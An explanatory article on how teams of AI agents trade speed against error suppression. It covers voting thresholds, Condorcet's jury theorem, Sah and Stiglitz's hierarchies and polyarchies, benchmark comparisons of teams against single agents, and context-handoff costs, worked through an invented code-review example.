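# Speed versus error suppression in the decisions of AI agent teams

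## What a team gains and pays when several agents decide together

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task, often in several steps and with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the path in advance. An agent team is a group of agents working towards one result, however many of their steps a programmer has fixed. An agent often makes different mistakes from one attempt to the next, so developers may have a team do the same work more than once and compare the results. This suppresses errors, but it takes more computing capacity and usually more time, and a comparison that throws out most wrong answers will sometimes throw out a right one.

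Teams also serve a different purpose, dividing up a large job. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent had instructions to split the work, 60 statements in all, among 999 helpers. If two helpers in such a team prove the same statement, one has wasted its effort, whereas a team built to suppress errors duplicates work deliberately.

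### Redundancy, voting, discussion and verification

Redundancy means having several workers do the same piece of work. (A worker is an agent that produces an answer or a vote, as opposed to one that checks or coordinates.) Redundancy alone produces several answers but no decision. The simplest way to reach a decision is voting, in which each worker submits a verdict and a fixed rule counts them. The rule is an acceptance threshold, written "k of n", under which a proposal passes if at least k of the n workers approve it. For example, a majority vote among three workers is 2 of 3.

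In a discussion round, workers see each other's answers and may change their own. This can spread what one worker has noticed to the rest of the team, but it can also spread a confident worker's mistake. Discussion also adds delay, because workers must wait for each other's answers before they can respond to them.

Verification means checking an answer after it has been produced. The verifier can be an agent, a program or a person, and need not be able to produce an answer itself. The Fermat project used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the thousand agents did not need to vote on whether a proof was right. A verifier that is another agent may send work back for revision, but Anthropic warns in *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) that such loops take more time and multiply the use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads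 and writes.

These measures are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a commercial service in which several agents examine a proposed code change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a verification step then filters out false alarms. The service divides the work and verifies the findings, but takes no vote. A customer might still assume that several agents independently judge every bug. An average review takes 20 minutes and costs 15 to 25 dollars.

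### The running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A software company uses a team of agents to approve or reject code changes, each of which is either good or bad. Each agent is right 80 percent of the time on both good and bad changes, and the agents' errors are independent. Reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, so the chance that an agent is still working after t seconds is e^(−t/10). Half of all replies arrive within 7 seconds, but one in a hundred takes more than 46.

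An AI reviewer can now approve changes that maintainers make to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, left approval to a human when it launched its review service, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The pressure to automate comes from the volume of code. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, describes developers who generate code far faster than their teams can review it.

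### What there is to measure

Latency is the time from request to decision. Average latency can be low even when some users wait a very long time, so engineers also track tail latency, the time taken in the slowest few percent of cases. They often measure it by the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 out of 100 decisions are ready. In *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso (2013) give the example of a server that typically responds in 10 milliseconds but has a 99th percentile of one second. In the running example, a lone worker has a mean latency of 10 seconds and a 99th percentile of 46 seconds.

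Throughput is the number of decisions a system completes per unit of time. Suppose the company runs nine workers, and each starts its next job as soon as it replies. Together they produce 54 replies a minute, which makes 54 decisions if every worker decides alone and 18 if every decision takes three replies. Cost per decision is the computing or money used for one decision, and the number of replies is a good enough measure here.

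A team can err by approving a bad change (a false acceptance) or turning down a good one (a false rejection). In a minority override, the team rejects a correct answer because most workers gave a different one. In an approve-or-reject decision, a minority override is always also a false acceptance or a false rejection. The term describes how the error happened, which matters because someone on the team had the right answer.

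One agent doing the whole task alone is therefore 80 percent accurate, takes 10 seconds and uses one reply. Anthropic advises developers to measure this single-agent baseline first, since without it they cannot tell whether a more elaborate arrangement helps.

When three workers deciding by majority vote replace one, false acceptances fall from 20 percent of bad changes to 10.4 percent, and false rejections fall by the same amount among good changes. But cost triples, throughput drops to a third, and mean latency rises from 10 seconds to 18.3 if the team waits for every reply.

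If the team keeps three workers but raises the threshold to 3 of 3, the cost stays the same, and so do throughput and latency as long as the team still waits for every reply. A bad change then passes only if all three workers get it wrong, which happens in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2³). But false rejections rise to 48.8 percent (1 − 0.8³), because a good change now passes only if all three get it right. Anthropic suggests adjusting the vote threshold in this way to balance the two kinds of error.

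Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between rejecting good changes and accepting bad ones. If 900 of 1,000 changes are good, the majority vote rejects about 94 good changes and accepts about 10 bad ones, for an accuracy of 89.6 percent. The unanimous vote rejects 439 good changes and accepts fewer than one bad one on average, for an accuracy of 56 percent. A company that runs a bank's payment system might still prefer the unanimous vote because it accepts fewer bad changes.

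A deadline can also reduce tail latency much more than mean latency. Suppose a lone worker has 30 seconds to judge each change, and the company rejects any change the worker hasn't judged by then. The longest wait is now 30 seconds, compared with a 99th percentile of 46 seconds before, but the mean falls only from 10 seconds to 9.5. About 5 percent of changes hit the deadline. If slow replies are as accurate as fast ones, false rejections rise from 20 percent to 24 percent and false acceptances fall slightly, to 19 percent. Doubling the number of workers in the pool doubles throughput without changing the error rates, but it shortens latency only if changes had been queueing.

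### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that the voters' errors are independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong reveals nothing about the others. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the group grows.

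*Bridging Dependence* (2026) states conditions that the short version leaves implicit, including that all voters are equally competent and that each picks one of exactly two options. The numbers in the running example are invented to satisfy the full list of conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains the theorem by comparison with a biased coin. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time may still show mostly tails in a few tosses, but over many tosses the share of heads settles near 80 percent, and the chance that it ends up below half approaches zero. The same effect makes a larger group less reliable when its members are wrong more often than right. Three voters who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority in only 35.2 percent of cases, and adding more such voters lowers that percentage further.

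For n voters, n odd, each right with probability p, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses the same formula to motivate a vote among three automated classifiers.

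If three workers are each independently right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is correct when all three or exactly two are right. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, where the factor of 3 is there because any one of the three could be wrong. The total is 0.896. With five workers, the probabilities of five, four and three correct votes are 0.328, 0.410 and 0.205, for a total of 0.942.

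| Workers (= replies per decision) | Majority right | Majority wrong, at least one worker right | All workers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | – | 20.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | below 0.001% |

The gains shrink quickly as the team grows. Going from one worker to three raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, or 4.8 points per extra reply. Going from five to nine raises it by 3.8 points, a little under one point per extra reply. Adding a fourth worker to a team of three, with a coin toss to settle ties, leaves accuracy at exactly 89.6 percent.

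All of this assumes that the agents err independently. Agents often share errors, and the theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, as *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out. The percentages in the table are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

### When the majority is wrong and one member is right

The three-worker vote gives the wrong answer in 10.4 percent of cases. In 0.8 percent of all cases, all three workers are wrong, so no way of counting their votes could have helped. In the other 9.6 percent (3 × 0.8 × 0.2²), two wrong workers outvote one who has the right answer. These cases account for twelve of every thirteen wrong decisions.

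A team that has only the vote count to go on does better to side with the majority than with a lone dissenter. Votes split two to one in 48 percent of cases, and the majority is right in four out of five of those splits. A team that always sided with the dissenter would be right in 60.8 percent of cases, far worse than one worker alone. The team cannot tell from the vote count when the dissenter is right, so it needs other information to recover those correct answers.

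The margin of the vote indicates how far to trust the result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that, under the same assumptions, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where q = 1 − p. At 80 percent accuracy per worker, a majority with a three-vote lead is right 98.5 percent of the time, and one with a one-vote lead is right 80 percent of the time. For a given accuracy, the probability depends on the lead and not on the size of the team. When nine workers split five to four, as they do in about 8 percent of cases in the example, the company has paid for nine workers, but their majority is only as reliable as a single worker's verdict.

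### Three fields with something to contribute

Distributed computing is the study of systems that run on many machines at once. Its engineers have long tried to build, in the words of Dean and Barroso, "a reliable whole out of less-reliable parts". They have worked out how many replies to wait for, what to do about slow machines, and how to carry on when some machines crash or send false reports. Applying their methods to AI agents takes some care, because two agents can disagree even when both are working properly. Two healthy copies of an ordinary program, given the same input in the same state, normally return the same output, so a disagreement between them is a sign that something has broken.

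Organisation studies deals with that kind of disagreement. In papers published between 1985 and 1988, the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz treated firms as arrangements of fallible people who judge projects. They compared hierarchies, where several levels must approve a project, with polyarchies, where any one of several units can accept it, and with committees that vote. Each arrangement strikes a different balance between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. Their work is the natural source for anyone setting an acceptance threshold, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) cites it in discussing agent committees.

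Neither field can supply the numbers for language models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents differ from people in many ways, including their breadth of knowledge and tendency to confabulate, and that researchers still know very little about how agents behave together in complex settings. Only experiments with agents can establish how often two copies of one model approve the same faulty change or talk each other out of a correct verdict.

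## Deciding whether the task needs a team

A vote among three workers uses three replies, so comparing it with a single reply from one worker makes the vote look better than it is. A fairer comparison is with one agent that has the whole team's budget, which it can spend on longer reasoning or on checking its own work. In the running example, a vote among three workers cut the error rate from 20 percent to 10.4 percent. If one agent with three times the budget errs less often than that, the company gets better decisions for the same money, though it probably waits longer for them because one agent has to reason in sequence. A developer should therefore first measure one agent at the team's budget, and then ask whether several agents could work on separate parts of the task at once.

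In a bug-hunting experiment with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, agents working as a group used about as many tokens per finding as agents working independently, when compared on the directories that both searched. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the Anthropic study, reports that the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using about 6.5 million output tokens, while a group of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 using about 27 million. Comparing these totals can mislead because the group chose to search more widely, and about half of its findings were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. The two methods found largely different bugs, with only 12 in common.

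### Teams against single agents on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across a wide range of work. The April 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each of which is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A summary from January 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes only 180 configurations, and the results changed between it and the April version.

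Besides the lone agent there were four kinds of team, each with three workers:

- In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out the work and combines the results over up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, the workers debate with each other for three rounds.
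- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

None of these is a plain vote among workers who have not conferred, so the results bear only indirectly on voting.

| Benchmark | One agent succeeds | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
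| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

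The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8 percent gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks. The mean change over all benchmarks and team types was −0.3 percent, but some changes were very large in both directions. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little because each configuration ran on only 20 tasks there.

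Kim and colleagues looked at the agents' logs to see why the results for financial analysis and Minecraft planning differed so much. A question about a merger can be divided among agents. One can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and another can assess the effect on operations. A single agent has to do all of this in turn and, in the logs, covered too little of it. To craft an item in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and then crafts the item, and each step depends on the one before. The centralised team nevertheless assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory (which every agent could already see) and one to do the crafting. Only the crafting agent was necessary, and the messages among the three used up budget that a lone agent would have used for the task.

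### How much weight these figures can bear

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This is plausible, since any team must spend effort on coordination, and a strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix. Most results in the table fit this threshold, but decentralised teams gained a little on WorkBench, where single agents already succeed 63 percent of the time.

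The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The threshold comes from one term in a regression, the interaction between the single-agent score and the number of agents. That term's p-value is 0.004 in the basic analysis, but it rises to 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard, when the analysis accounts for the relationship between results on the same benchmark. The paper calls the threshold its most robust finding based on a different term, the single-agent score by itself. That second term remains significant after the correction, but it shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

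The 45 percent threshold does not carry over to the running example either. A worker there is right 80 percent of the time, but the question has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues studied long tasks with tools, in which guessing almost never succeeds.

Coordination also adds many turns of reasoning. A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average, while independent teams needed 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3, an overhead of 58 to 515 percent. The paper calls these token overheads, but the percentages exactly match the rise in turns, and elsewhere it states that every system had the same total of reasoning tokens. The budgets may not have been equal, however. The appendix limits a single agent to 10 steps but allows a centralised team 45 (three workers, five rounds, three steps per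 round). If the teams did have larger budgets, their losses to a single agent are stronger evidence against using a team, and their gains are weaker evidence for it.

Error amplification is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, a difference that Kim and colleagues attribute to a coordinator that checks work before combining it. Both figures are "trace-level" estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 percent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

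Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict performance by itself once the regression included the other factors (p = 0.658). It had a significant effect in combination with the single-agent score (p = 0.022). But Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement one value for all six benchmarks, so the regression included only five values for amplification and could hardly separate its effect from those of other differences between arrangements.

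The full regression forecasts scores poorly. It explains about 37 percent of the variation in configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), and a simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Yet the full regression picks the best of the five arrangements for 87 percent of the left-out configurations. It can do this with inaccurate forecasts because picking the best arrangement only requires getting the order right. If a team would score 70 percent and a single agent 60, forecasts of 50 and 40 still pick the team.

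However, the left-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks and the same models. Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on web research with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). It predicted that the hybrid team would do best with each model, and was wrong every time. A developer could use the equation to decide which arrangement to test first, but would still need to test it.

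### How much time dividing the work can save

Amdahl's law, a standard result in distributed computing, sets a ceiling on how much faster a job can run when several machines share it. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel and n agents split that part evenly, the speed-up is

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

Suppose one agent takes 100 seconds to review a large code change. It spends 80 seconds reading files that other agents could read separately, and 20 seconds on a final judgement that depends on all of them. Four agents need 20 + 80/4 = 40 seconds, a speed-up of 2.5. Eight agents need 30 seconds, so doubling the team saves only 10 seconds. No team, however large, can finish in less than 20 seconds. These figures leave out the time agents spend communicating, so real teams should do worse.

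The law applies to dividing work, not to repeating it. Three workers who each review the whole change and then vote take at least as long as one.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of language models obey this ceiling. They gave teams of one to five identical agents three programming jobs of 20 subtasks each. They also varied how far the subtasks depended on one another, from a most parallel version in which 18 of the 20 were independent to a most serial version in which 16 depended on each other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. These details come from the March preprint. The work appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 18 November 2026, according to a research index entry, Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026).

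With five agents, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of about 3.6 when 90 percent of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 when 20 percent is. The teams followed this pattern when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, with parallel jobs speeding up most and serial jobs hardly at all. Even on the parallel jobs, teams mostly stayed well below the limit, although those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of it.

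Results were much worse when the agents had to divide the work among themselves (the paper's "decentralised" arrangement). The median speed-up was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. The median was 1.36 when subtasks were assigned in advance ("centralised"). Decentralised agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's work, or started on a function before the code it relied on existed. Their teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for centralised teams. They also exchanged more messages, and their token use grew with team size but their speed did not.

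One advantage of letting agents choose their own work was that a fast agent could take on tasks a slow one had not started. The gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds in self-organising teams and 2.64 seconds in preassigned ones. But even preassigned teams gained little from dividing serial jobs, finishing 1.13 times as fast as one agent while using 5.8 times as many tokens.

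Calling this setup "centralised" is generous, because the researchers had already divided the work and no agent had to. A real coordinating agent takes time, uses tokens and sometimes divides a job badly, as the Minecraft teams did. The comparison is therefore good evidence against leaving agents to organise themselves, but weaker evidence for putting another agent in charge.

Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of cooperating coding agents, reports that they do much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, puts the loss at nearly half of the agents' capability.

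### Long tasks and the cost of handing over

A task that doesn't divide into parallel parts may still be too long for one agent. Language models tend to make more mistakes as their context, the text they must keep in view, gets longer. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but it must rely on the notes its predecessor left. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. The attention tax is the extra risk of failure from a long context, and the handoff tax is the extra risk from losing information between agents.

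Their illustration is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds k = 400 tokens to the context, and each token raises the chance of failure at later steps by λ = 0.000005, so every transaction the agent has already processed adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk to the current one. A handoff costs h = 0.02, roughly a 2 percent chance of failure, and the note left for the next agent is s = 300 tokens long. (Strictly, the model adds up logarithms of success probabilities, which for small risks are nearly the same thing.)

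Now compare one agent doing all L transactions with a chain of fresh agents doing one each. The lone agent's extra risk starts near zero and grows steadily, so over the whole ledger it averages about λkL/2 per transaction, less the small cost λs of reading the notes. The chain pays h at every handoff. The chain therefore wins when

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

With these numbers the right-hand side is 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and the chain does better on longer ones. Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. On long ledgers the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/λk), which is between four and five here. If a model's accuracy did not fall as its context grew, handing over would never be worthwhile, however long the task.

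Anchan and Sen then ran an experiment on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7 percent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent with over 36,000. The multi-agent system gave each agent five transactions and had it write a note of about 225 words for the next agent.

| Transactions in ledger | One agent, final balance correct | Chain of agents, final balance correct |
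|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

From the measured taxes, Anchan and Sen calculated that the chain should start to outperform the lone agent at about 10 transactions. They ran no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so that prediction is untested. They also settled some details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete. The budgets were equal per transaction rather than in total. On the 20-transaction ledgers, the chain generated twice as many tokens as the lone agent, and nearly all the extra tokens were notes. On the 100-transaction ledgers, the two generated about the same number, but the lone agent read ten times as much because it reread its growing history at every step.

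The advantage comes from the fresh context, not from having a second agent. In the model, a single agent that periodically clears its context and continues from its own notes counts as a chain. A developer whose agent loses track on long tasks could try clearing its context this way before building a team.

### Voting against longer reasoning

Anchan and Sen compare a vote among N workers, each with the same budget, to one agent with N times that budget. The comparison is only theoretical, since their experiment involved no voting. As the team grows, the vote's error rate falls until the only errors left are on cases that most workers get wrong. The single agent's error rate also falls, until further reasoning stops helping. With a large enough budget, the better choice is whichever levels off at the lower error rate.

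In one example, an agent is wrong 16 percent of the time at the basic budget and can't get below 8 percent however long it reasons. If all workers in a team give the same verdict, right or wrong, in some fraction of cases and err independently in the rest, the error rate of their vote can't fall below that fraction of 16 percent. Voting therefore has the lower error rate in the long run if the fraction is below about one half.

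A company considering a small team needs to measure whether a single agent with the same total budget would do better. Suppose the company in the running example triples one agent's budget and finds that its error rate falls from 20 percent to 15. The three-worker vote, at 10.4 percent, is then more accurate on the same budget. It is also faster, with a mean of 18.3 seconds against 30 if reasoning time grows in proportion to the budget. If the single agent's error rate had instead fallen to 8 percent, the company would have to decide whether saving about 12 seconds with the vote was worth the extra mistakes.

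Two experimental studies that Anchan and Sen summarise suggest that agent teams often do no better than simpler methods. Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or outperformed teams on questions that require several facts, when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six systems that design agent teams automatically with self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. Self-consistency uses a vote but no other part of a team's machinery, and it did better almost everywhere, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

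The same study found an exception on a task where investors' transactions were hidden in long tables of prices. A division of labour designed by human experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about $555, compared with $478 for self-consistency. The same design raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because that model failed too often even on the small subtasks.

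### Whether newer models change the answer

Better models do not always make teams less useful. In the web-research test by Kim and colleagues, three models had the same score for general ability, but the benefit of a team depended on how well a single agent did on the task. The best team improved on a single GPT-5.2 agent only from 45 to 48 percent, while it raised Gemini 3 Pro from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48.

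Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35 percent, a team of four solved 57 percent, and an organisation that worked in phases, exploring alternative approaches and having a team check each promising answer, solved 78 percent. The step from 57 to 78 percent is only five more problems. The 35 percent is also a score for independent agents rather than for one agent with the whole budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra computing. Still, the results are evidence against the view that stronger models have no use for teams, at least on problems that the model usually fails.

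On tasks of fixed difficulty, the case for a team probably weakens as models improve. When a single agent scores higher, a team has fewer errors to correct. Anchan and Sen also predict that models that handle long contexts better will complete longer tasks alone before handing work over is worthwhile. Any measured crossing point therefore goes out of date when the model changes. Measuring it again need not be expensive, since the entire ledger experiment, with 40,600 calls to a small model, cost about ten dollars and took 27 minutes.

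## Choosing how many approvals a decision needs

A company that uses a vote must also choose how many approvals a proposal needs. A simple majority is the usual choice but often not the best. The best threshold depends on how many proposals are bad, how much harm each kind of error does, and how strict the workers are. Sah and Stiglitz's mathematics for firms applies to agents with little change as long as the agents' errors are independent.

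### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) begins with an organisation of two people. Each approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. A hierarchy needs both approvals, so it passes a project with probability p², where p is each person's probability of approving it. A polyarchy needs only one approval, so it passes the project with probability p(2 − p).

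The workers in the running example approve 80 percent of good changes and 20 percent of bad ones. With two of these workers, a hierarchy passes 64 percent of good changes and 4 percent of bad ones, while a polyarchy passes 96 percent of good changes and 36 percent of bad ones.

The two structures reach different decisions only when the two people disagree. Choosing between them therefore means deciding what to do with a split verdict. Sah and Stiglitz show that the hierarchy is better when

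$$\alpha\, x_1\, p_1(1-p_1) < (1-\alpha)\, x_2\, p_2(1-p_2)$$

where α is the share of good projects, x₁ the gain from accepting a good one and x₂ the loss from accepting a bad one. The left side is proportional to what the organisation gains by accepting good projects with a split verdict, and the right side to what it loses on bad ones.

In the running example, one approval and one rejection cancel out, because the workers are equally accurate on good and bad changes. If 10 percent of changes are bad, a change with a split verdict is still nine times as likely to be good as bad. One approval should therefore be enough unless a false acceptance does more than nine times as much harm as a false rejection.

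### Five workers, five thresholds

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to committees of any size. The chance that at least k of n members approve a proposal, written h(k), comes from the same formula as the chance of a correct majority, except that p is now the probability that a member approves and the sum starts at the threshold k. A polyarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee with k = 1, and a hierarchy the same rule as one with k = n. For five workers from the running example, the results are:

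| Approvals needed | Good changes approved | Good changes rejected | Bad changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 0.03% |

Each step down the table reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. Requiring 4 of 5 approvals instead of 3 stops about nine in ten of the bad changes that would otherwise be accepted, but the team then rejects more than a quarter of good changes. If approval must be unanimous, the team rejects two thirds of good changes, even though each worker is right 80 percent of the time.

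### Putting a price on the errors

To choose a row, the company needs to know the share of changes that are bad (b), the cost of a false acceptance (C_A) and the cost of a false rejection (C_R). The expected loss per change is

$$L(k) = b\, C_A\, h_{\text{bad}}(k) + (1-b)\, C_R\,\bigl(1 - h_{\text{good}}(k)\bigr)$$

Suppose again that 10 percent of changes are bad, and count costs in units of one false rejection. The expected losses per 1,000 changes are then:

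| Approvals needed | Both errors cost the same | False acceptance costs 20 times as much | False acceptance costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68 | 1,345 | 6,723 |
| 2 of 5 | **32** | 531 | 2,633 |
| 3 of 5 | 58 | **168** | 631 |
| 4 of 5 | 237 | 250 | **304** |
| 5 of 5 | 605 | 606 | 608 |

The majority rule is best when a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, and requiring 4 of 5 approvals is best when it is 100 times as harmful. In the second case unanimity is hardly better than a majority, so a company that demands full agreement because bad changes are very harmful loses almost all the benefit it could have gained by requiring 4 of 5.

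When both kinds of error are equally harmful, the loss is the number of wrong decisions, and requiring 2 approvals out of 5 is best. This rule is 96.8 percent accurate, compared with 94.2 percent for the majority rule. A change with two approvals and three rejections is still more likely to be good than bad. Its odds of being good were 9 to 1 before the vote, and the one extra rejection divides them by four, leaving 9 to 4.

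The same reasoning gives the best threshold without a table. When exactly j of the five workers approve a change, the odds that it is good are 9 × 4^(2j−5) to 1, which is 2.25 to 1 for two approvals, 36 to 1 for three and 576 to 1 for four. The company should approve a change when these odds exceed the ratio C_A/C_R. So 3 of 5 is best for any cost ratio between 2.25 and 36, and 4 of 5 for any ratio between 36 and 576. Because these ranges are wide, a rough estimate of the costs is usually enough.

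The share of bad changes matters as much as the costs do. At a cost ratio of 20, the best rule is to require 2 of 5 approvals if 1 percent of changes are bad, and 4 of 5 if half are. A company that improves its code-writing agents should therefore consider requiring fewer approvals.

Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best threshold moves closer to a majority as reviewers become more accurate, provided the reviewers are equally accurate on good and bad projects. At a cost ratio of 50, for example, the best threshold is 4 of 5 when reviewers are right 80 percent of the time and 3 of 5 when they are right 90 percent of the time.

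Reviewers may also judge one kind of change more accurately than the other. Suppose each reviewer is stricter and approves only 60 percent of good changes and 5 percent of bad ones. At a cost ratio of 20, the 2 of 5 rule now loses 124 units per 1,000 changes and the majority rule loses 288. A strict reviewer's approval is strong evidence that a change is good, so the team needs fewer approvals.

The size of the team and the threshold should be chosen together. With the original workers and a cost ratio of 20, one worker loses 580 units per 1,000 changes. The best rule loses 404 units with two workers (2 of 2 must approve), 302 with three (2 of 3), 217 with four (3 of 4) and 168 with five (3 of 5). A fourth worker did not improve accuracy when a coin toss settled ties, but it helps here because the company can settle every tie by rejecting the change, and a false rejection is the cheaper error.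 The fifth worker saves another 49 units, so it is worth adding only if a reply costs less than about a twentieth as much as a false rejection.

### Asking one worker after another

A hierarchy and a unanimous committee make the same errors but do different amounts of work. The committee collects every verdict, while the hierarchy stops at the first rejection. According to Sah and Stiglitz's formula, a hierarchy of n members consults on average

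$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{n-1} = \frac{1-p^n}{1-p}$$

of them about a project that each approves with probability p. With five workers that is 1.25 for a bad change and 3.36 for a good one. A polyarchy stops at the first approval, so the numbers are the other way round: 1.25 for a good change and 3.36 for a bad one.

If 10 percent of changes are bad, the hierarchy needs 3.15 replies per change and the polyarchy 1.46, compared with five for a committee. The polyarchy needs the fewest because most changes in the example are good, and it settles those quickly. A team that screened mostly bad proposals would use fewer replies with a hierarchy.

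Saving replies does not always save time. At 10 seconds per reply, the hierarchy takes 31.5 seconds on average, whereas five workers who start together have all replied after 22.8 seconds. The polyarchy takes only 14.6 seconds. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that committees cause the least delay, but they assume that delay grows with the number of evaluations made one after another. In the running example, a committee that waits for every vote also has to wait for its slowest member. (A committee can avoid some of this wait by collecting votes in parallel and deciding before the last one arrives.)

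The error rates in the table apply to a hierarchy only if each worker judges the change independently. A worker who sees that three colleagues have already approved may look less carefully, so a developer should hide earlier verdicts from later reviewers.

### Mixed structures

Organisations can combine the two forms. Sah and Stiglitz describe a polyarchy of hierarchies, in which a project passes if all n members of any one of m units approve it. The probability of acceptance is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m. Two pairs of workers from the running example would approve 87.0 percent of good changes and 7.8 percent of bad ones, which is better than one worker on both counts. If the second pair reviews only the changes the first rejects, and each pair stops at its first rejection, the structure uses 2.4 replies per change.

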